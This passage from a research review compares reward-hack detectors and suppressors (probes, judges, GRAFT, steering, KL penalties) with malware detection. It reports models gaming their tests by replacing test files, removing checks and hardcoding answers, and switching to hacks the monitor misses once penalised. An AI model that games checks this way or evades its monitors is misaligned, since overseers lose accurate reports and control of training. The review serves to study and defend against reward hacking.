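- An activation probe with the penalty kept hacking at 0%. With screening, one run learned to hack.
- A judge was less accurate and did more harm to the model's programming. Its penalty still gave some protection, but two of its three screening runs learned to hack.

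The probe did surprisingly well given that its accuracy during training was only about 80%. Ariahw and colleagues suggest that it may have picked up early signs of hacking. However, they had trained it on three ways of tampering with tests, including the one in the experiment, so its success doesn't show whether it would stop new exploits. They could test this in their existing environments by training the probe on two of the three and using it to suppress the third.

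Their rewards also make it possible to work out how well a penalty would cope with a new exploit. A successful hack earns 3.5 and an honest failure earns 0.5. If the monitor catches a share R of the hacks and subtracts P from each, the average hack earns 3.5 − RP. Hacking pays less than honest failure only if:

P > 3/R

At a recall of 90%, the penalty has to be above 3.3. Ariahw and colleagues used 3, which left the average hack with a reward of 0.8, and they say this is why one run failed. If the monitor caught only a quarter of the uses of a new exploit, the penalty would have to be above 12. A penalty that large would badly punish any honest answer the monitor flagged by mistake.

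Recall can also fall during training. In the runs that learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy dropped about 16 points from start to end. In one run with the judge, answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at classifying long answers. There were too few of these runs to be sure that the model was learning to evade the monitor.

### Confining hacks to parameters that can be deleted

A penalty creates an incentive to find hacks that the monitor can't detect. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that avoids this by leaving the reward unchanged and using the monitor only to decide which parameters each answer updates.

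GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to a model, one to keep and one to delete. Each training step uses three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Effect on the kept set | Effect on the deletable set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not flagged | Normal update | Normal update |
| Flagged as a hack | No update | Double update |
| From a separate task with no known hacks | Normal update | Switched off |

The double update makes up for the missing one. Without the double update, the model would learn less from flagged answers than from others, so the monitor would again act as part of the reward. After training, the developer deletes the second set, which ideally removes the hacking too.

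#### Hacks that the monitor could not see

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment with an editable test file. The model could cheat in three ways: replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that each number is used once, or swap in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case where the model replaced the test, but no cases of the other two cheats.

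With an ordinary penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the check in about 26% of runs. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of runs during training, but the two hidden hacks never became common. After deletion, the total hacking rate was 1.6%, down from 4.7% before training.

This is a good outcome, but there were too few hidden hacks to show whether deletion removes them. Ward and colleagues explain that a model already earning full reward from a visible hack has little to gain by finding another. The protection would probably disappear if the hidden hack earned more reward or the model found it first.

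They also trained a tiny model, SmolLM2-135M, in six simpler environments, and in some the hidden hacks did appear throughout training. In one, the model answered easy questions and earned a bonus for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed". Under a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. GRAFT greatly reduced both visible and hidden hacks once the deletable set was removed. But the visible and hidden hacks are closely related, like two variants from one malware family.

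#### Hardcoded answers in another environment

Appendix D.1 of the paper may have the best test of suppressors on a new exploit type. Ward and colleagues took the models trained on Countdown-Code and gave them LeetCode programming problems in a similar format. In these problems, a model could hardcode the answers to a visible test, which is impossible in Countdown-Code because each puzzle has only one case.

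| Training on Countdown-Code | Tests that always pass | Hardcoded answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| No suppressor | 19.2% | 31.2% |
| Reward penalty | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| Preventative steering | 1.7% | 34.7% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | 3.2% | 30.8% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| GRAFT without routing, after deletion | 1.9% | 19.1% |
| LeetCode practice only | 0.1% | 7.2% |

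Preventative steering is the method in the table most like those of Meek and colleagues. It computes the average difference in activations between hacking and honest runs, adds this vector to the model's activations during training, and removes it afterwards. Since the vector already pushes the model towards hacking, the hope is that training won't change the model's parameters to do the same.

It cut the rate of the familiar exploit from 19.2% to 1.7% but did not reduce hardcoding. The reward penalty had much the same effect. A developer who measured only the familiar exploit would have thought both methods worked very well.

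GRAFT returned hardcoding to about its original level. The rate was high before deletion, which suggests that the deletable set had learned something broad enough to include an exploit that never occurred in Countdown-Code.

But the comparison favours GRAFT, because its separate task with no known hacks also consisted of LeetCode problems. A model trained only on those problems hardcoded answers just as rarely. Training on those problems can't explain the whole result, since a version that seems to have had the same training but no routing still hardcoded answers 19.1% of the time.

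The effect also depended on the prompt format. Ward and colleagues tried five prompts that looked less like the training prompts. Before deletion, the hardcoding rate stayed high for only one of them, in which the tests were visible but read-only. For the other four, it was within about two points of the original model's rate, so deletion had almost no extra hacking to remove, and it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. GRAFT therefore worked on a new exploit in a familiar format, but these results don't show that it works on new exploits in general.

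#### Does the deletable set learn hacking in general?

When hidden hacks do occur in training, GRAFT can work only if the deletable set generalises from the hacks that the monitor catches. Ward and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The deletable set might already make a hidden hack so likely that the model has little left to learn from it. Or the deletable set might contain features useful for all hacks, so that training strengthens those features instead of building new ones in the kept set. They have little evidence for either, and warn that GRAFT can fail if the deletable set doesn't generalise.

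The researchers also tried GRAFT on a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, trained on examples from Terminal Wrench. Half of the examples were hacks, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while the original model cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, most methods had low hacking rates, and no method was clearly best.

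This result is impressive for so few labels, but Ward and colleagues chose the labelled hacks at random, so they probably included every common exploit type. A better test would leave all hacks of one type unlabelled and check whether that type disappears along with the others.

### Penalising change instead of hacks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, suppress hacking without a detector or any examples of hacks. Their idea is that a model has a default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under other instructions too. They train the model under one system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's request, and penalise it for changing its behaviour when there is no system prompt:

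loss = ordinary training loss + w × KL(new model, original model)

KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the two models' responses without a system prompt. The weight w was 0.05.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B with the same run_tests() exploit that Ariahw and colleagues used. The ranges cover four system prompts, including one that forbids hacking.

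| Training | Hacking rate | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 37.3–43.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.8–54.7% | 43.3–45.4% |
| With a penalty for change under the training prompt | 0% | 38.9–42.0% |
| With a penalty for change under no prompt | 0–0.2% | 42.7–45.1% |

Both penalties stopped the hacking. Only the second kept most of the gain in programming skill, but the differences in skill are small compared with the variation between runs.

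This suppressor was built without using any exploits, so in a sense every exploit is new to it, which makes it attractive for hacks nobody has thought of. But Zhao and colleagues tested only one exploit in reinforcement learning, and it was easy for this method to suppress because the original model almost never used it.

The penalty depends on how rare a behaviour was to begin with. Suppose training raises the rate of a hack to 50%, and count only whether each answer is a hack. If the original rate was q, then:

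KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/q) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/(1 − q))

The penalty is about 2.8 for a hack that the original model used 0.1% of the time and 0.22 for one it used 20% of the time, which makes it about twelve times as large for the rare hack. If the original model already flatters its users or hardcodes answers fairly often, the method will do little to discourage these habits and may even help preserve them.

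The penalty can also fail when training teaches the hack directly. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of several kinds of shortcut. The penalty mostly confined the hacking to the training prompt, where the hacking rate was still 74.2%. Under other system prompts, the rate was 10.7% with the penalty and 69.5% without it.

### What each suppressor was built from and tested on

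The table puts the main results side by side. The rates come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Suppressor | Built from | Tested on | Hacking without it | Hacking with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ariahw and colleagues: probe with penalty | Three kinds of test tampering | One of the three | 79% | 0% |
| Meek and colleagues: capping | Hacks on impossible coding tasks | Other tasks from the same benchmark | 27% | 0–10% |
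| Meek and colleagues: original vectors, new strengths | Coding runs | Natural-language hacks | 42% | 23–34% |
| Meek and colleagues: refitted vectors | Coding hacks and new target sentences | Natural-language hacks | 42% | 6–23% |
| Wu and Tang: multiplied penalty | Sentences about shortcuts outside coding | Rewriting the test function | 78.9–99.9% | 15.1–24.9% |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues: steering at −0.25 | Stories with no hacks | Editing tests on one task | 97% | 39% |
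| Ward and colleagues: preventative steering | Hacks in Countdown-Code | Hardcoded answers on LeetCode | 31.2% | 34.7% |
| Ward and colleagues: GRAFT | Replaced tests in Countdown-Code, plus honest LeetCode practice | Hardcoded answers on LeetCode | 31.2% | 7.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues: penalty for change | No hacks | Replacing the test function | 41.8–54.7% | 0–0.2% |

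## How far does the comparison with malware hold?

Anyone who expects reward hack detectors to fail in the way malware detectors have is arguing by analogy. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Malware detectors built from known families often catch less malware from new families.
2. The causes are how researchers find their examples, which cues detectors learn from them, how rare malware is, and how its authors respond to detection.
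3. Reward hack detectors work under the same conditions.
4. No difference between the two problems is large enough to cancel the effect.
5. Therefore, reward hack detectors will catch fewer hacks of new types, and the loss will be about as large as for malware.

The first premise, that malware detectors lose recall on new families, is true, although the loss ranges from none to nearly total. The other premises are less certain. The conclusion could also be only partly right, because reward hack detectors could lose some recall on new exploits, but less than malware detectors lose on new families.

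### Why learned detectors struggle with novelty

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intruders on their networks, even though researchers had studied the idea extensively and machine learning worked well in other fields. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't. To recommend a book, an online shop only has to find customers with similar tastes. An intrusion detector that has learned what normal traffic looks like has to pick out whatever doesn't fit, which is hard because normal traffic varies a great deal. An alarm also shows only that something is unusual, so the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap.

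They were writing mainly about detectors that learn from normal traffic alone. Malware classifiers and most trained reward hack detectors also learn from bad examples, but that doesn't solve the problem. A classifier with two categories has to put a new exploit in one of them, and an exploit unlike any known hack may well be closer to the clean runs than to those hacks.

The best reply is that a new attack can still resemble old ones if the detector uses the right features. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes a file from the fynloski family, which first appeared four months after the training data ended. A classifier using static features scored it 0.36, where 1 means certainly malicious, and labelled it harmless. But rules that described behaviour flagged it, because it did some of the same things as three older families. So the second premise seems right about the causes,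 but how much they matter depends on which features the detector uses.

### Conditions that the two problems share

Researchers can only label hacks that somebody has noticed. To build Terminal Wrench, Bercovich and colleagues ran over 40,000 attempts to cheat on 1,860 tasks and had a language model judge each attempt. They kept the 395 tasks with at least one recognised hack and, after further attempts and checks, confirmed 331. If models cheated on a task only in ways the judge missed, that task was left out. Malware collections have the same bias when researchers rely on antivirus products for their labels.

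In both fields, detectors can also rely on cues to where a sample came from instead of signs of the behavior they are meant to catch. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to predict early in training which exploits a model would come to use in more than 10% of its attempts. Its best method had a perfect AUROC on 16 cases. But eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on data without exploits, so the method mainly had to distinguish two kinds of training. EleutherAI warns that the real task would be much harder. Careful sampling can reduce this problem. When Quan and colleagues added clean runs from MALT to their benchmark, they looked first for runs of the same model on the same task as each hack.

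Malware is a weaker comparison when hacks are common. Harmless files far outnumber malicious ones, and hacks are similarly rare for the best-behaved models, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs on Gray Swan's test. False alarms are a much smaller problem when monitoring a model that cheats this often.

Finally, new kinds of attack arise partly because defenders block the old ones. Saul and colleagues cite evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner flags them. Models in training can also change tactics. When Ward and colleagues penalised a model for replacing its test, it learned to remove a check instead.

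The third premise therefore holds fairly well, except that hacks are not always rare.

### Judges that know what the task is for

A malware classifier usually has no record of what the user wanted a program to do, but a reward-hack monitor can normally read the task in the transcript and compare it with what the model did. This could help it recognise a hack that doesn't resemble any earlier one.

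Saul and colleagues tested something similar for malware. They gave Gemini 3 Pro reports of what 1,000 programs, half of them malicious, did in a virtual machine, and asked it whether each one was malicious. It caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. At those rates, if one program in 100 were malicious, only about a tenth of the programs it flagged would be malware.

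One of Gemini's mistakes was to flag a harmless program partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Gemini correctly identified what the program did but didn't account for how often harmless programs do the same. The change looked suspicious on its own, but a rule the researchers based on it matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs.

The researchers dealt with this by having Gemini write rules from one month's malware, then discarding any that matched a harmless program from that month. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed this and other checks. The researchers grouped similar rules together and labelled a file as follows:

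- If no rule matched, the file was harmless.
- If rules from more than six groups matched, it was malicious.
- Otherwise, Gemini read the report and decided.

The table compares this method with decision trees that use static features. Each figure is the average of 12 monthly miss rates.

| Detector | Missed from families in training | Missed from new families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision trees, static features | 6.0% | 24.4% |
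| Behaviour rules, with Gemini for unclear cases | 5.3% | 13.9% |

The rules missed far fewer files from new families than the decision trees did, but they still missed more than twice as many files from new families as from known ones. Part of their advantage may come from a looser threshold, since their false-positive rate was 0.24%, compared with 0.10% for the decision trees.

Gemini's training data could have included this malware, because the files date from 2019 and 2020. To check, Saul and colleagues repeated the process with malware from 2026 and got a similar recall of 93.9%. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the high recall. But they did not hold out whole families this time, so the result doesn't show whether the gap on new families is the same.

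Judges of reward hacks have a clearer statement of purpose, but they still miss some hacks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests detectors on six training runs where the model learned to exploit a grader that used a written rubric. Monitors with a fixed procedure raised no alarm on three of the six runs. Giving them the model's score did not make them more accurate on the others. Kezendirane's judge also missed an exploit that its prompt did not name, although the judge had the task and the full record of actions.

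A judge that understands the task should therefore lose less accuracy on new exploits than a signature would, but there is no good reason to expect it to lose none.

### Do hacks spread from one exploit type to another?

Separate malware families usually come from different authors, but all of one model's hacks come from the same parameters. If learning one exploit makes a model more likely to use others, the exploits may share a cause that a detector or suppressor could target.

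EleutherAI tested whether hacking spreads this way using djinn, a collection of coding problems. Each problem has a checker with one deliberate flaw, such as accepting any program that contains a particular comment. The problem also includes a hint that a model could use to work out the flaw. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types.

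When told to look for exploits, both GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B succeeded on about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. So GPT-OSS's tendency to hack extended to new types of exploit, while Qwen mainly became better at hacking when told to.

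In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 exploit types and tested it on ten others. The hacking rate on the new types rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last. This result needs checking. EleutherAI states that the training and test types did not overlap, but the training details mention 611 problems from the "test split", and the reported number of steps per epoch fits about 600 problems better than the 674 in the training set. This may be an error in the write-up, or EleutherAI may have set some problems aside. But if the model trained on the test problems, the 61% would not be evidence that hacking spread to new exploit types.

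Every problem contained a hint about the flaw, so the models may have learned to act on hints instead of learning to cheat, which could also explain both results. EleutherAI notes that the exploit types were very similar in style and format, so they could be closer to variants of one malware family than to separate families.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change. Models were trained on arithmetic puzzles, where the usual hack was to rewrite the checking function, and then given programming problems from HumanEval, where the hack was to hardcode answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that were hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's low figure for Qwen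 may therefore reflect the training method as well as the model.

These shares could rise without any increase in hacking. If training on puzzles made the models worse at programming, fewer honest solutions would pass, and hacks would make up a larger share of those that did. Also reporting hacks as a share of all attempts would show whether this happened.

Even if hacking spreads from one type of exploit to others, detectors trained on the known types may not work on the new ones, as Beigi and colleagues found for code gaming and sycophancy. A shared tendency to hack can therefore make things worse for a developer, since the model uses new exploits that the detector misses.

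EleutherAI's follow-up also gives reason to doubt that a probe for intent to cheat would catch hacks early. The researchers searched the model's reasoning in successful hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Hacking rate | Hacks examined | Hacks with no such words in the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.3% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 192 | 16.7% |

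The early hacks looked accidental, and only later ones looked deliberate. A model could intend to cheat without stating it in its output, but if the early hacks were accidents, there was no intention for a probe to find.

Because one kind of hacking can lead to others, stopping known hacks during training might also prevent unknown ones, a benefit with no clear parallel in malware. Khalifa and colleagues penalised Qwen2.5-7B for tampering with the puzzle files. As they increased the penalty, the model's hacking rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, although the penalty never applied to hardcoded answers.

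Ward and colleagues saw almost no such benefit from a penalty in the same puzzle environment. The most likely reason is that their monitor missed two of the three ways to cheat, so the model still earned rewards for hacking. Khalifa and colleagues could catch all the tampering by comparing the files before and after. Penalising known hacks may prevent new ones only when the detector misses very little during training.

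### Control over the environment

Antivirus companies can't choose which computers malware will attack, but AI developers build the tasks they use to train and test their models. They can therefore add hidden tests, which can detect a hack without examples of the exploit. In djinn, an answer counts as a hack if it passes the flawed checker but fails a secure one, whatever trick the model used.

Unintentional bugs can still look like reward hacks under this method. EleutherAI found that such bugs accounted for many of the apparent hacks in an early version of djinn.

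Developers can also make exploits harder to carry out. Khalifa and colleagues recommend keeping the checking code in files that the model can't edit and monitoring files for changes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests this kind of hardening. But hardening only helps developers who use it. On one benchmark, Bercovich and colleagues found that agents could get past more than 15% of the checks. The exploits in Terminal Wrench are also specific to individual tasks, so fixing one task doesn't protect the others.

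The possibility of a secure second check seems the most dependable of the differences that favour reward hack detectors. Where such a check exists, a new exploit may be no harder to catch than an old one.

### Where reward hacks are the harder problem

#### Selection during training

Malware authors test their programs against detectors and revise them, which takes time. Reinforcement learning does something similar automatically, over a very large number of attempts. If a detector lowers the reward for the hacks it recognises, training will tend to favour hacks that the detector misses and that still earn a high reward. Models can also learn to hack quickly. After fine-tuning on data in which only 1.2% of examples were hacks, several of Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to exploit the puzzle environment within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

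Reinforcement learning may make reward hacking more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for its variant R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one pair of models on one benchmark, so it is only suggestive.

Developers can reduce this problem by keeping one monitor separate and using it only for checking, because the selection pressure to evade a monitor is much weaker when its verdicts never affect training. They can also stop a run and return to an earlier version of the model, whereas nobody can withdraw a malware family from circulation. GRAFT, Ward and colleagues' method, avoids part of the problem by leaving the reward unchanged. However, the malware record is no guide to how quickly a detector loses recall under this kind of pressure.

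#### Few exploit types

EMBER2024 contains 6,787 malware families, and Saul and colleagues found 520 families in one public collection of samples from 2026. For reward hacks, Terminal Wrench has 11 exploit types, djinn has 26 and TRACE has 54. With so few types, detectors have less variety to learn from, and researchers can't test detectors on many new types.

Researchers can create more exploit types by planting flaws, as EleutherAI did with a different flaw in each checker. But they can only plant flaws that somebody has already thought of. The examples are also unevenly spread across types. In the follow-up, the largest training type had 125 problems and the smallest had two.

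#### No established exchange of samples

Security companies have shared malware for years through services such as VirusTotal. The nearest equivalent for reward hacks is a set of separate datasets that researchers have only begun to combine. Quan and colleagues had to reconcile the labels, formats and terms of use of their eleven sources, some of which restrict who may pass the data on.

Harmless examples are easier to obtain for reward hacking than for malware. Saul and colleagues could not collect new harmless programs for their 2026 test, partly because copyright often prevents researchers from distributing them. AI researchers can generate transcripts without reward hacks whenever they need them.

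However, sharing reward hacks carries a risk that storing malware doesn't. If published transcripts end up in a model's training data, they could teach the model to hack, and Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that a small share of such examples may be enough. Quan and colleagues encrypt one part of their benchmark, 1,473 responses about models that fake good behaviour, because the source of that part requires it.

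#### Disagreement about what counts

The term "reward hacking" covers exploiting a learned grader, passing only the visible tests, tampering with the environment and neglecting goals that nobody measures. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining these into one rate. It recommends that researchers report how they decided what counted as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

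Monitors and humans also disagree about individual cases. Khalifa and colleagues compared their monitor's labels with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values from 0.60 to 0.81. With that much disagreement, some apparent misses on a new exploit type will be disputes about the label.

Malware detection has similar disputes over grayware and family names, so this is a difference of degree. Some environments also have an exact definition of a hack. For example, under Khalifa and colleagues' definition, a puzzle answer that passes the test but doesn't reach the target number is a hack, so no judge is needed.

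Together, these differences don't support the fourth premise in its simple form. A secure second check could remove most of the loss, but training against a detector could make the loss larger than any documented in malware detection.

### Which security remedies carry over?

#### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

Setting aside files that looked strange for their predicted class greatly improved Drebin's results on the remaining files. AI developers could do the same with transcripts. During training, they can discard a doubtful answer and sample another, whereas an antivirus company must eventually decide whether a customer's file is safe.

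If the unfamiliar answers include honest, creative solutions, discarding them means the model learns less from such solutions. The semantic gap also remains, since an unusual transcript is not necessarily a hack. A new hack that resembles honest work may also escape rejection, as a new malware family can. Researchers could measure how often this happens by leaving one exploit type at a time out of the training data and counting how many hacks of that type the detector sets aside.

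#### Retraining on a few new examples

Drebin became much better at detecting a new malware family after training on ten samples of it, and retraining could work even better for reward hacks. Malware analysts usually have to wait for more samples to appear, but a developer who finds one hack can collect more by running the model on the same task hundreds of times, though these will all closely resemble the first.

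Somebody has to notice the first example of a new hack before the detector can be retrained on it. Retraining may also be too slow if the model is learning from the detector's verdicts at the same time. Beigi and colleagues describe retraining a reward model as a one-time fix that the model being trained can eventually get around. It would be safer to pause training, update the detector and return to a version of the model from before the hack became common.

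#### Sharing samples

An exchange would help most with the shortage of exploit types, since each developer probably sees only some of them. Each sample should include the task and its checking code as well as the transcript, as in Terminal Wrench, so that other researchers can reproduce the exploit with their own models and make clean runs on the same task. Access controls would reduce the chance that the hacks enter training data.

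#### Layering unlike detectors

Saul and colleagues built *Trident*, which takes a majority vote of the decision trees, the behaviour rules and Gemini. It caught 96.4% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.03%, while the decision trees alone caught 93.6% at 0.10%. It also did slightly better than decision trees retrained every month, without needing new labels.

Voting helped because the detectors failed on different files. The decision trees missed many files from new families. The rules mostly missed programs that crashed or did little in the virtual machine, but static features can still describe those programs.

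To see why such differences matter, suppose three detectors each miss 20% of new hacks and wrongly flag 2% of clean runs, and their errors are independent.

| Flag a run if | New hacks missed | Clean runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular detector flags it | 20% | 2% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.8% | 5.9% |

If the detectors all miss the same hacks, every row has a miss rate of 20%. Three language models with the same prompt could easily miss nearly the same hacks. A judge, a comparison of files and an activation probe are more likely to miss different ones.

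Majority voting can miss new exploits, because two detectors that miss a hack will outvote the one that catches it. For rare but serious hacks, it would be better to send a run to a stronger judge or a person whenever any detector flags it. Layering seems the most promising of the four remedies, since it doesn't require anyone to have seen the new exploit first.

### What carries over and what does not

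The methods for testing detectors carry over almost unchanged from malware to reward hacks. In both fields, detectors look better than they are when the data is split at random or when thresholds are chosen using held-out data. These problems come from how the detectors are tested, so they don't depend on how similar reward hacks and malware are.

Researchers have seen some of the same causes of failure in both fields. Classifiers trained on Android apps and on Terminal Wrench transcripts learned cues to where the samples came from, and narrow rules missed both new malware and new reward hacks. Developers can therefore use malware research to decide what to look for, but they still have to check whether each cause affects their own detector.

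No single malware percentage can serve as a forecast for reward hacks, because the percentages vary too much even within malware. Dambra and colleagues' static model lost recall on unseen families, but their dynamic model did not lose recall on the same families. Saul and colleagues' rules missed 5% of the files from new families in one month and 26% in another. None of these figures includes the effect of training a model against its detector.
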